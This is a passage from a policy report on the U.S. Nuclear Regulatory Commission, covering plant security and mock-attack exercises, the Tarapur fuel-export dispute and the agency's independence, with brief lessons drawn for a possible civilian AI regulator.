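Money probably helped too. In 1991 the program had about 300 engineers reviewing reactor designs and changes, and its laboratories planned to spend about $68 million to remove asbestos ahead of stricter federal rules. The program also did not have to sell electricity at a competitive price, so it could afford to run its training reactors mostly below full power. But money alone was not enough, since the weapons program also had a large budget and still polluted its sites. Naval Reactors also had a reason to spend its money on being careful, because the Navy depended on working reactors.

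GAO's review makes it unlikely that the laboratories' and prototypes' record looks good just because so few outsiders can check it. Its staff had full access and read thousands of secret documents, and they questioned the classification of only 11. Naval Reactors agreed that six of those should not have been secret. The six included one about a mild electric shock from a vending machine, while reports of chemical spills and radioactive contamination were often unclassified. GAO still thought the secrecy had made the public suspicious, because people near the laboratories could not see the evidence that reassured GAO's staff.

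That evidence is now 35 years old. GAO carried out the review because of allegations about Knolls, and GAO (1980) similarly examined 17 complaints from two former instructors at a Connecticut prototype. No outside agency has a standing duty to check the safety of naval reactors.

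## How a civilian regulator handles nuclear security

A nuclear plant has to withstand attackers as well as accidents. Saboteurs who destroyed the right equipment at a power plant could cause a meltdown, and intruders at a plant that makes naval fuel could steal uranium suitable for a bomb. The NRC sets the security requirements for both kinds of plant, although it has no troops or intelligence service and does much of its licensing in public.

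### Section 204 and the proposed guard force

Section 204 of the 1974 Act created an Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards inside the NRC. The office had to ensure that licensed plants and materials were protected against "threats, thefts, and sabotage", and to review how companies accounted for their special nuclear material. In consultation with ERDA, it also had to write contingency plans for attacks.

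ERDA remained in charge of safeguards at its own facilities. Congress divided security as it had divided safety, mostly according to who ran the plant. Highly enriched uranium came under the NRC at a private fuel factory and under ERDA at a weapons plant, though a thief could make the same bomb with uranium from either. The two agencies still had to cooperate. Their joint task force finished a report in July 1976, and the agencies released an unclassified version as *Joint ERDA-NRC Task Force on Safeguards* (1977).

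Earlier studies and hearings had raised the idea that the federal government should help guard commercial nuclear material directly. Section 204 required the new office to report within a year on whether it needed a security agency of its own. NRC's *Security Agency Study* reached Congress in August 1976, several months late, and advised against creating one.

The study's staff compared federal guards with properly trained private ones on 16 points, such as alertness, fitness, weapons and arrest powers. They found significant differences on only three, including who would command during a crisis, and no clear overall advantage for either. The NRC could set the same training and equipment standards no matter who employed the guards.

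A federal guard force would also have overwhelmed the NRC. Its staff thought the country might have 150 reactors and 10 fuel plants within about ten years, which could require about 6,000 guards and perhaps 1,000 support workers. The entire agency then had a staff of about 2,250. The NRC had another good reason to refuse. If it employed the guards, it would have to inspect its own work, which was the same problem the AEC had.

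The staff were less confident about outside help because they found no way to guarantee that a strong police force would reach a plant within minutes of an alarm. They considered soldiers, the FBI, U.S. marshals and ERDA, and concluded that a standing duty to rescue nuclear plants would distort each agency's main mission and require a new law. A plant's own guards and barriers would have to hold off attackers until the police came. Private guards could not use automatic rifles for this without new federal legislation, and Congress did not let the NRC authorize such weapons until 2005.

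The study's case for private guards depended on the NRC training and certifying them properly, which the NRC was not yet doing in 1977. That April, GAO (1977) described the guard forces at the power plants it reviewed as "generally ineffective and inefficient". The NRC agreed that the plants' security systems were inadequate. GAO's *Nuclear Powerplant Security* attributed much of the variation in security between plants to the NRC's failure to define the minimum threat a utility had to prepare for. New rules defined a minimum threat in March 1977 but did not require better guards.

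Federal guards might have done no better under such vague instructions, so GAO's findings are weak evidence for a federal force. But they show that a regulator must tell companies which threats to guard against if it leaves security to them.

### From an intelligence report to a mock attack

The NRC now handles nuclear security through the design basis threat, which GAO's *Nuclear Power* explains is a description of the attackers a plant must be ready for, including their number, training, weapons and tactics.

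The NRC's threat assessment staff review reports from the intelligence agencies and decide which are relevant to nuclear plants. A bombing overseas, for example, might show what a group can build without showing that it could get into a reactor. The staff then recommend what threat plants should have to defend against, and the commissioners decide what to adopt. The NRC also coordinates nuclear security policy with NNSA and the Defense Department through a joint committee.

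There are two design basis threats because the risk differs by type of plant. Power reactors must defend against sabotage that would release radiation, while plants that handle the most dangerous material, including naval fuel, must defend against its theft or diversion.

Each company then designs and pays for its own defense. It hires and trains armed guards, builds barriers and alarms, protects its computers and checks the backgrounds of people who want to enter. The tightest restrictions apply to the vital area, which contains the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Material accounting, the regular measuring and recording of nuclear material, is a defense against insiders in particular. It can reveal the loss when someone removes small amounts over many months, which an insider might do without ever having to fight a guard.

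NRC inspectors check all this, but an inspection can't show whether the guards would win a fight. Since 2005 the law has required the NRC to evaluate a plant's security at least every three years, and the evaluation must include a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack on the plant. Congressional Research Service (2006) describes a team from outside trying to enter the vital area and damage or destroy equipment there. Both sides use laser gear in place of live ammunition, and advisers from the military's Special Operations Command take part.

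*Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) describes how the NRC had been grading these exercises. Inspectors rated the defense effective, ineffective or, if they could not reliably tell who had won, indeterminate. If the defense was ineffective, the company's plan had failed, and the NRC issued a finding against the company. The company had to correct the weakness, but the NRC put the finding in its lowest category of safety significance. King, then the agency's top staff official, asked the commissioners to change this system.

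### Attacks by an enemy state

Under a 1967 regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, a company applying for a reactor license does not have to include features specifically to protect the plant from attack by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person".

The AEC adopted the rule while considering two reactors at Turkey Point, Florida. An opponent of the plant had argued that it should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The AEC answered that the country relied on its armed forces to deal with such threats, and that a private company had no practical way to build a plant that could resist modern weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

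This is a sensible division of work, but the word "enemy" does not mark the boundary very well, because guards who see armed men cutting the fence cannot know whether a foreign government sent them. In practice, the design basis threat is a much better guide to what the guards must be able to stop, because it depends on the attackers' strength and methods, not on who they work for.

A company's guards might not be able to defeat an attack that exceeds the design basis threat but falls short of a military invasion. The government has to deal with such attacks, but no single agency is responsible for defending a particular power plant.

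### Secrets and public hearings

The NRC must keep some details of a plant's defenses from the public, but it cannot treat them all as classified. Plant managers, local police and people who contest a license may need some of those details, and most of them have no security clearance.

Some licensees work with classified information. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, for example, is Restricted Data, the category of nuclear secrets created in 1946. A company that needs such information must obtain a clearance for its facility, and each employee who uses the information needs a personal clearance. NRC rules for these licensees overlap with the government's general manual for contractors, and the agency has proposed removing the duplication.

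For most plants, the more important category is Safeguards Information, which Congress established in 1980. It covers unclassified details that would help an attacker, such as a plant's security plan and the location of equipment vital to safety. A person can see it only if they need it for a particular job and pass a background check, which is easier than getting a security clearance. The NRC can punish someone who discloses it without authorization.

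The public version of the design basis threat is therefore quite general. For instance, it includes the possibility that attackers may have inside help, but omits how many attackers a plant must be able to defeat.

A party to a licensing hearing can still dispute a plant's security. The hearing board may let the party's lawyers and experts read Safeguards Information under a protective order, and may then hear that part of the case in private. A citizens' group can argue in detail that a plant has too few guards, but it cannot share the protected information with the plant's neighbors. Classified evidence is handled under separate procedures.

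These procedures take time, and the NRC is speeding up its hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that new rules set strict deadlines, usually 18 months for the most complex applications. A group that must wait for background checks may have little time left to study a security plan.

Security also gets less independent expert review than safety does. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside panel that questioned the Fermi 1 permit, does not cover threat assessment, physical security or mock attacks, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Congress and GAO can examine the secret details but do so only occasionally. GAO has issued both classified and public versions of its findings since at least 1977, when *Commercial Nuclear Fuel Facilities Need Better Security* (Staats, 1977) summarized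 a classified report on fuel plants for the public.

Even so, the NRC has handled secrets for half a century without becoming a defense agency. Safeguards Information may be its most useful idea for a civilian AI regulator, which would also have test results that it could not publish but that people without clearances would need.

### The response to September 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001 made the NRC reconsider how strong a plant's attackers might be. It created an Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response and ordered plants to improve their defenses. In April 2003 it revised the design basis threat by order, without a public rulemaking first. Congressional Research Service (2008) quotes the NRC as saying the revised threat was the "largest reasonable threat" that a regulated private guard force should have to defend against under existing law.

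That standard combines a judgment about what terrorists might do with one about what a company can fairly be asked to stop. The NRC has to make both judgments, but it needs to keep them separate. Otherwise, when it leaves a weapon out of the standard, nobody will know whether it did so because terrorists were unlikely to have the weapon or because guards would struggle to defend against it.

GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants*, published in March 2006, found that the NRC had not kept its threat assessment separate from industry feedback. The threat assessment staff had shown their draft to the nuclear industry, which objected to some of the weapons, and had then changed some of their recommendations. GAO still thought the process was generally logical, and it confirmed that important parts of the new threat, including the number of attackers, largely matched the staff's original recommendations.

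NRC officials said that further analysis of intelligence had led to the changes. GAO did not find this false, but it concluded that the process "created the appearance" that the staff had based changes on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible. The commissioners had also made policy judgments without explicit criteria that an outsider could review. GAO recommended that they adopt criteria and that a different office collect the industry's comments.

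Danielle Brian, director of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, saying the report confirmed that the industry had improper influence and could lobby the NRC's security staff to lower their standards.

GAO's evidence supports the milder conclusion. It shows that the NRC's staff made changes after companies objected, but not that the objections caused the changes. The NRC could not easily prove its innocence because the intelligence it cited was secret. In an ordinary safety dispute, a critic could have examined the agency's calculations. When the public has to take a regulator's evidence on trust, the regulator needs to be more careful than usual about whom it consults and when.

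GAO also compared the threat the NRC required plants to defend against with the one DOE used for its own sites, and found that the NRC's requirements for sabotage were generally less rigorous. A weaker requirement for power plants may be reasonable, since DOE is a government department with a large security budget and some of its sites hold finished weapons. But a sabotaged reactor would release the same radiation whichever agency had set its security requirements.

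GAO found that the plants had substantially upgraded their security after 2001. It was less satisfied with the mock attacks, and reported that a lapse at one exercise it observed might have let the guards learn the scenario in advance.

#### The lawsuits

The NRC put the revised threat into its regulations in January 2007. The consumer group Public Citizen and others sued because the rule did not require plants to defend against attack from the air. The NRC replied that aviation security and the military were responsible for stopping hijacked planes. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the rule in 2009. The same year, the NRC separately required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit one.

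The agency did worse in an earlier case about environmental reviews. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit held that the NRC could not simply refuse to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a proposed storage site for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The Third Circuit disagreed in 2009, in a case about a New Jersey reactor. Both courts left the NRC to decide how many attackers a plant should be able to defeat.

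### Fewer inspections and a new kind of exercise

In 2026 the NRC cut back its security inspections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) estimates that the new program will use about half the previous resources. Inspectors will examine computer security every three years instead of every two, and material accounting at power reactors only for a particular reason. These changes carry out Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump told the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules.

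The mock attacks are changing the most, as Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, records in the commission's April decision.

| Feature | Before 2026 | Three-year cycle from January 2026 | After that cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises at each plant | Two run by the NRC | One run by the NRC, and one run by the company with NRC inspectors present | One run by the company with the NRC observing |
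| Result | Effective, ineffective or indeterminate | Weaknesses to learn from and correct, under the April decision | Plan due by June 2028 |
| Mock attackers and laser gear | Provided by the NRC | Provided by the NRC for its own exercise | No longer provided by the NRC |

Companies may now also write the scenario for the NRC's exercise. The NRC still chooses the targets, the routes of attack and which features of the threat to include, and it must approve the finished scenario.

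King gave some good reasons for these changes. Simulations and safety pauses can distort a mock battle, so a plant may lose for reasons that would not matter in a real attack. The labels had also encouraged companies to treat the exercise as a contest and argue over the scenario. But King had also asked for two NRC exercises at each visit, because a single one may end quickly or test only one route into the plant. Some industry representatives called that an increase in oversight, and the commissioners kept the number at one.

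The agency's staff also plan to adopt a scoring system that would limit how many features of the design basis threat one scenario can combine. The industry is developing the system, modeling it on one that DOE uses. King acknowledges in the paper that people might think the exercises no longer test the whole threat, and that company-written scenarios might raise doubts about independence.

Those doubts are reasonable, because a company that helps write the test and later runs it has an interest in a test it can pass. When the NRC reviews a scenario for approval, it should catch one that is plainly too easy, but it may not catch one that avoids a weakness only the company knows about. The public will also lose information, because the NRC's annual report to Congress will no longer include the number of plants whose defenses failed.

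The last stage of the plan may also raise a legal problem. Under the 2005 law, the commission "shall conduct" the evaluations and must reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the exercises. The NRC could plausibly argue that it is still conducting the evaluation if it watches and judges an exercise the company runs, but the conflict of interest will be harder to control.

#### The proposed security rule

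In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed a larger change, which would replace many detailed security rules with performance standards. The NRC would set what a company's defense must achieve, and the company would choose how to achieve it. The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future costs. Nearly all of the savings would go to the industry.

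The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which criticized the AEC's emergency cooling rule in 1971, opposes most of the proposal. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), UCS argues that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident did. It also objects that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely on local police. UCS welcomes stronger protection for the more highly enriched fuel that many new reactors would use. It adds that the NRC recently eliminated the security office it formed after September 11.

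The NRC's approach makes sense for a very small reactor that could not release much radiation even if attackers destroyed it. Such a plant should not need the guard force of a large one, but detailed rules written for large plants could require it to have one. Relying on the police would be hard to justify for a large plant, because they would have to arrive before the attackers could do serious damage, and the NRC's own study concluded in 1976 that nobody could guarantee they would.

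## How the NRC and the cabinet departments share nuclear export decisions

A company that wants to export a reactor or its fuel needs a license from the NRC, which took over export licensing from the AEC in 1975. Some exports, such as uranium for India, also raise questions of foreign policy, which the President normally decides, but Congress had made the NRC independent of him. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which had the NRC apply the legal tests for an export but let the President overrule its decision, subject to reversal by Congress.

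### India's 1974 test

In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. At the hearings published as U.S. Senate (1980), Senator John Glenn recalled that Washington had told India four years before the test not to use American materials in a nuclear explosive.

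Another witness, Henry Rowen of Stanford University, said that India's ambassador had claimed the device was entirely Indian. The State Department at first supported this claim but later had to retreat from it. This gave Congress some reason not to leave decisions about nuclear exports to the State Department alone.

The NRC opened eight months after India's 1974 nuclear test and soon began ruling on new shipments of fuel to India. Some critics thought an agency outside the President's control should not have such a visible role in foreign policy, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (GAO, 1981). Others worried that the extra step made the United States look like an unreliable supplier. President Ford set procedures for export licensing by executive order in February 1976, according to a note in the U.S. Code, and Congress wrote its own procedures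 into law in 1978.

### One application for reactor fuel

Under 42 USC 2155, a company that wants to ship low-enriched uranium to a foreign power plant applies to the NRC, which starts its review immediately and sends any questions to the executive branch.

The Secretary of State prepares the executive branch's judgment on a proposed nuclear export after collecting the views of the Departments of Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NRC cannot issue the export license until the Secretary reports that the export would not be "inimical to the common defense and security". The departments have 60 days to complete this review. The Secretary can allow more time in the national interest, but must tell the foreign affairs committees of both chambers of Congress.

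The NRC then has to decide for itself whether the export meets criteria that Congress wrote into the U.S. Code. Several of them rely on the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world. For a fuel shipment, the NRC must find that:

- IAEA safeguards will cover the fuel, earlier American exports under the same agreement, and any special nuclear material that comes from them.
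- The recipient will not use any of this for a nuclear explosive, or for research on one.
- The recipient will protect the material adequately against theft and sabotage.
- The recipient will not pass it to another country without American approval.
- The recipient will not reprocess the used fuel, which would separate its plutonium, without American approval.

These conditions apply only to what the United States has supplied. A country could meet all of them and still make a bomb in a plant it had built itself. Congress therefore added a stricter requirement, in the U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures*, that countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. These are called full-scope safeguards.

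Congress delayed this requirement to leave time for negotiations. It applied to any application filed after September 10, 1979, and to an earlier one if the first shipment "would occur" on or after March 10, 1980. The President could waive it for a particular country, subject to review by Congress.

The NRC makes a "reasonable judgment" based on the recipient's assurances and on what the government knows, and does not have to send its own inspectors abroad. If the export meets the legal requirements, the NRC must issue the license. Otherwise it publishes its decision, including any dissents, and sends the application to the President. The President can authorize the export by executive order after finding that withholding it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger the common defense and security.

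The NRC cannot stop an export by doing nothing, either. If it has not finished its review 60 days after receiving the executive branch's judgment, it must explain the delay to the applicant in writing. After 120 days, the President can authorize the export if he finds further delay excessive and makes the same findings. He has to wait longer if the NRC has begun public proceedings, or if it asked the executive branch for more information within the first 60 days.

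The executive branch has more power than the NRC over nuclear exports. It can stop an export by judging it unfavorably, but an unfavorable finding by the NRC only sends the case to the President.

A presidential order overriding the NRC must wait 60 days of continuous session, during which both chambers of Congress can block the export by passing a concurrent resolution, which does not need the President's signature. In 1983, however, the Supreme Court struck down a similar power in immigration law in *INS v. Chadha*, partly because Congress had used it without sending its decision to the President. The export provision remains in the U.S. Code, but Congress probably could not enforce it today. A neighboring section, on countries that test weapons or break safeguards, requires a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

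### The Tarapur fuel

The first serious test of the Act concerned fuel for Tarapur, a power station near Bombay. Under an agreement signed in 1963, India would run Tarapur only on American fuel, and the United States guaranteed the supply until 1993. India maintained that if the fuel stopped, it would no longer be bound by the agreement. It could then reprocess the roughly 200 tons of fuel it already had, which contained more than a ton of plutonium.

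The NRC considered Tarapur shipments three times under the Act.

| NRC decision | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1978 | 2 to 2 | President Carter authorized the export, and the House voted 227 to 181 against blocking him |
| March 1979 | 3 to 2 in favor | The NRC approved the export |
| May 1980 | 4 to 0 against | Carter authorized the export, the House voted 298 to 98 to block him, and the Senate voted 48 to 46 not to |

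In 1978 India still had two years to accept full-scope safeguards. Carter argued in *Export of Special Nuclear Material* (Carter, 1978) that the United States should use the time to find an arrangement both countries could accept, and that refusing the fuel would make this less likely. Two years of talks did not change India's position.

#### How the NRC came to refuse

The 1980 case involved two shipments of fuel, each containing nearly 20 metric tons of uranium, and five shipments of replacement parts. The NRC received the first fuel application in September 1978. The executive branch took six months to recommend approval and another three to answer the NRC's follow-up questions. In August 1979 the NRC asked what a change of government in India would mean for the export. The State Department replied on May 7, 1980.

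By then Indira Gandhi was prime minister again and had refused to rule out more "peaceful" explosions, and the grace period had ended on March 10. The State Department argued that the exports still did not require full-scope safeguards, because the applicant had filed both applications before the deadline and had reasonably planned to make the first shipments before March 10.

Leonard Bickwit, the NRC's general counsel, called that position "not defensible" in *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act* (Bickwit, 1980). He thought Congress had meant the date the fuel would actually leave. Otherwise, he pointed out, a 1975 application to send highly enriched uranium to South Africa could remain pending for years and still escape the requirement. In March, another NRC legal office had called the same question about a shipment to Spain "extremely close", though it also thought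 Bickwit's reading was probably the better one.

On May 16 the commissioners adopted Bickwit's reading. They also doubted that India would keep its promises about the American material, because India had made those promises conditional on further supplies of fuel. The vote was 4 to 0, and the absent fifth commissioner, Richard Kennedy, agreed with the result. Kennedy also said he would support the President if he authorized the exports anyway. In its order, the NRC took no position on whether the President should do so.

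John Ahearne, the NRC's chairman, had voted for the 1979 shipment after what he described as long thought and a 30-page opinion. He told the Senate that the 1980 case had needed little debate because the law was clear. He also thought that the NRC should not make foreign policy and had not needed to in this case.

#### Carter's order and the votes in Congress

Carter signed an order authorizing all the exports on June 19, 1980. In his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980), he said that refusing the fuel would let India claim the United States had broken the agreement, and that India might then reprocess the fuel it had. He argued that supplying more would keep American controls in place and the two governments talking. He also wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He insisted that the grace period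 covered these exports, so they would not be a precedent for waiving full-scope safeguards.

Commissioner Victor Gilinsky told the Senate that Carter's argument would apply equally well to every later shipment until 1993. Each delivery would also give India more plutonium, making the United States more afraid to stop. "If we are now worried about 100 bombs' worth of plutonium," he said, the United States would soon be twice as worried about 200. Rowen described India's position as a kind of blackmail.

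One possible compromise was to authorize only the first shipment. The NRC's staff estimated that India's fuel factory would need that shipment by August 1980 but could wait for the second until September 1981. Commissioner Joseph Hendrie thought that if the first shipment went ahead, India could hardly claim that the United States had cut off its fuel. Carter's fear of losing control over the old fuel was reasonable, but it was a weaker reason for authorizing both shipments at once than for authorizing the first.

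TIME's *Carter Pulls One Out* reported that Carter lost votes on the exports in the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He then lost in the full House on September 18. After the Senate's June hearings, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie had told Carter that further soundings might show a resolution against the exports was unlikely to pass the Senate (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*, Muskie, 1980).

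He was right, but only narrowly. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Carter telephoned several wavering senators from Air Force One, and on September 24 the Senate rejected the resolution after more than seven hours of debate. If two senators had changed sides, Congress would have blocked the fuel export.

### Did the NRC's role help?

The fuel was exported despite the NRC's refusal. Before the vote, the State Department had told the commissioners that Carter was prepared to authorize the exports if they refused. But because they refused, he had to take public responsibility for a decision that his officials had presented as a routine application of the law. He had to give Congress written reasons and then win enough votes in the Senate. If State had been the licensing agency, it could have approved the exports on its own reading of the deadline.

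The Act also produces a better public record than diplomacy usually does. The NRC has to announce its proceedings and decisions, record its votes and publish a written opinion whenever commissioners disagree. But outsiders have fewer rights than they do when the NRC licenses a domestic reactor. The NRC can hold a hearing on an export if it thinks one would be useful and in the public interest, but nobody has a right to a formal one.

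Critics complained most about delay. In its 1981 review, GAO found that the NRC had issued licenses for minor exports on time, and that these made up about 85 percent of all licenses issued. Most licenses for major exports, such as reactors and highly enriched uranium, had missed the deadlines. This was usually because the recipient did not meet American conditions, there were problems particular to one country, or one or more agencies doubted whether the export met the conditions.

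The NRC was one of those agencies, but the other causes would have remained without it. In the Tarapur case, the executive branch took nearly nine months to answer the NRC's August 1979 questions, and the NRC decided nine days after receiving the answer. The NRC's questions caused part of that wait, but India's change of government was an obvious subject to ask about because Ahearne had relied on the previous government's good behavior when he voted for the 1979 shipment.

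Buyers might also turn to other suppliers, and the United States would then lose influence over the buyers' nuclear programs. In 1980 GAO found little evidence that American companies had lost sales because of the Act, according to a summary of GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy*. American policy before the Act, however, had contributed to the loss of reactor orders in Brazil and Iran. By 1981 GAO thought American companies were at some disadvantage because foreign buyers expected trouble from parts of the law. This disadvantage came from the whole policy, including conditions that the State Department would have had to apply even if the NRC had not existed.

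After the Three Mile Island accident, critics added that exports distracted the NRC from reactor safety. GAO considered this and the earlier objections but did not find enough reason to recommend removing the NRC from export licensing. GAO's list of recommendations did include letting an applicant insist on a referral to the President once the NRC had spent 120 days on an export that the executive branch supported.

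In most cases the NRC's role made little difference to the outcome. Gilinsky and Commissioner Peter Bradford wrote in March 1979 that the commission had considered more than a hundred major applications and sent only one to the President. GAO said in 1981 that the Act had had no obvious effect on the countries that worried Congress most, though it thought three years was too short a time to judge.

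The arrangement works best when Congress gives the regulator a question it can answer without making foreign policy. The NRC could establish whether India had accepted inspections at all its nuclear plants. It was much less able to judge whether India would keep its promises for another decade, and the commissioners split over that in 1979. The President was the right person to judge whether refusing the fuel would push India toward the Soviet Union. If Congress ever gives a civilian AI regulator a say over foreign access to frontier models, it could usefully divide the questions the same way.

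### Technology, dual-use goods and changes up to 2026

The NRC licenses nuclear equipment and material but not the knowledge of how to design or make them. Four agencies are mainly responsible for different parts of the nuclear trade.

| What a company or government wants to do | Lead agency | Main rules | Other agencies involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export reactors, major equipment or nuclear material | NRC | Part 110 of its regulations | State, Energy, Defense and Commerce contribute to the executive branch's judgment |
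| Share nuclear technology with foreigners or assist their nuclear programs | Energy | Part 810 of its regulations | State must agree to exports of sensitive technology |
| Export dual-use goods, which have ordinary uses but could help make a nuclear explosive | Commerce | Its export control rules | State, the NRC, Energy and Defense are consulted |
| Agree on nuclear cooperation with another country | State | Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act | The President approves the agreement and Congress reviews it |

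Under the U.S. Code, the NRC consults State, Energy and Commerce and then decides which components and other items are important enough to nuclear explosives that exporting them requires an NRC license. Commerce controls sensitive goods that the NRC does not license, and the Code requires it to consult the NRC, State, Energy and Defense.

A single reactor sale can involve all four agencies. The United States and the buyer's country need a cooperation agreement, which State negotiates, before the NRC can license the export. The seller may need Energy's permission to share design information with the buyer's engineers, and a Commerce license for some of the other equipment.

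The Department of Energy controlled technology exports less carefully than the NRC controlled equipment exports, at least in the 1980s. A summary of GAO's *Nuclear Proliferation*, from 1986, reports that Energy still had no objective standards for authorizing exports, although GAO had recommended them, and that it had authorized some exports of sensitive technology without review. This matters because the United States cannot take back knowledge of how to make bomb material once another country has it.

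The Department of Energy overhauled its Part 810 rules in 2015. The revision made clear that the rules also cover sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Steptoe's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule* (2015). It exempted information that was already public and changed the list of countries for which companies have general authorization.

Under a general authorization, the Department of Energy approves certain kinds of assistance to a country in advance, so companies do not need permission for each project. The approval covers assistance such as technology for commercial reactors and for making fuel that contains no plutonium. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 Generally Authorized Destination List* (2026) explains that a country qualifies only if it has a cooperation agreement with the United States and raises no other policy or security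 concerns. China and Russia have agreements but are not on the list of approved countries.

Singapore and the Philippines joined the list in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Officially Welcomes Singapore and the Philippines to the Generally Authorized Club* (2025). Energy Secretary Chris Wright added Thailand on April 13, 2026, bringing the total to 51 destinations (Department of Energy, 2026). American companies can now help Thai engineers with a commercial reactor design without first getting the department's approval, though they must report the work. They still need an NRC license to export the reactor or its fuel.

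Congress has kept the 1978 division of work. It has also directed the NRC to coordinate its export licensing with its work with foreign regulators, under the U.S. Code's *International nuclear export and innovation activities*.

*Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (Department of Energy, 2025) shows that an office in NNSA, the weapons agency, administers Part 810. Its staff have good reason to understand how civilian technology can help a country build a bomb. But their department also promotes nuclear power, and it presented Thailand's addition to the general authorization list as a way to streamline American exports. General authorization makes sense for ordinary reactor technology in a country with a good record, though it means Energy makes its main judgment when it lists the country, before it knows which companies will share what with whom.

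## How the NRC's independence was built and how it has been reduced

The President can overrule the NRC on a nuclear export, but only the commissioners can issue or refuse a reactor license. Presidents have therefore influenced licensing mainly by choosing who sits on the commission. Congress limited that influence by setting fixed terms for commissioners and restricting the grounds on which a President may fire them. Since 2025 President Trump has put the NRC's rules under White House review, ordered the agency to rewrite them and fired a commissioner. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down another agency's protection against such firings, and the NRC's protection has the same wording.

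### The protections of 1974

Most of the protections are in one section of the 1974 Act, now the U.S. Code's *Establishment and transfers*.

| Protection | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Five members with equal votes, three of whom must be present | One official deciding a safety question alone |
| Five-year terms, with one ending each year | A new President replacing the whole commission at once |
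| No more than three members from one party | One party filling every seat |
| Removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | A President firing a member over a vote |
| No outside job or business | Members earning money from the industry they regulate |
| The NRC's own technical staff and research office | Dependence on promoters of nuclear power for evidence |
| Fees from applicants and licensees | Safety reviews competing with reactor development for money |

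Congress staggered the terms by appointing the first five members for one to five years. Unless members leave early, a new President can't appoint a majority until his third summer in office. The party limit is weaker than it looks, because it caps the President's party at three seats but doesn't require him to fill the other two.

The AEC's commissioners had the same protection against dismissal, but they also had to promote nuclear power. Once another agency took over promotion, the protection had a clearer use, because a President who wanted more reactors could not fire a commissioner for voting against one. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* concludes that fixed terms and limits on removal have together given officials considerable independence, though an official may still choose to follow the President's wishes.

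Fees are a more doubtful protection. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so its reviewers do not have to compete with a reactor development program for the same money, as the AEC's did. But Congress still controls the agency's budget. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut it by a third unless the NRC adopted less prescriptive regulation, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). The NRC also collects more in hourly fees for a slow review than for a quick one, which makes any delay look suspicious. Longstreth and colleagues, whose organization promotes innovation in energy, would cut or abolish application fees and have taxpayers pay instead.

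Presidents have always had some influence over the NRC, because they nominate its members, choose its chairman and approve its budget requests. In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Stein writes that they have picked commissioners to tighten the rules, to loosen them and to stop the waste repository at Yucca Mountain. He concludes that the NRC was never fully independent of politicians. He thinks it must stay independent of the industry, and that it is equally important for its commissioners, staff and advisory committee to keep checking one another.

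### A stronger chairman after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 showed that five equal commissioners could not run an emergency. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate, and it found that the NRC's chairman and members were unclear about their roles. A study the NRC paid for described the agency's office directors as running "independent fiefdoms".

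Carter's Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980 left policy, rulemaking and decisions in individual cases to the five commissioners. It gave the chairman nearly everything else, including spending, emergency command and most hiring. The chairman also proposes the heads of the main offices, whom the other commissioners must approve.

The plan also ended the direct access to the commissioners that the Senate had won for the three main office directors in 1974. The directors now report to an executive director, who reports to the chairman. Any employee can still approach the commissioners about a critical safety problem that others are neglecting.

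This was a sensible response to the accident, but it also gave the President a quicker way to influence the agency. The President can replace the chairman at any time, although the chairman's seat on the commission is for a fixed term. A new President can therefore use his first day in office to change who manages the NRC's staff, long before he can choose most of the commissioners.

A strong chairman can also be hard for his colleagues to restrain. In 2011 the other four commissioners complained in a letter to President Obama's chief of staff that Chairman Gregory Jaczko was intimidating the staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Congressional Democrats defended him. According to Stein, the White House quietly pressed Jaczko to resign but let the problem continue for another seven months.

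### A new mission and three White House interventions

Congress made the first of the recent changes in 2024, when it passed the ADVANCE Act with overwhelming support from both parties. The Act required the NRC to license and regulate efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. It also required a new mission statement, which the NRC adopted on January 24, 2025. The old statement described the agency's job as licensing and regulating to protect the public, while the new one describes it as protecting the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

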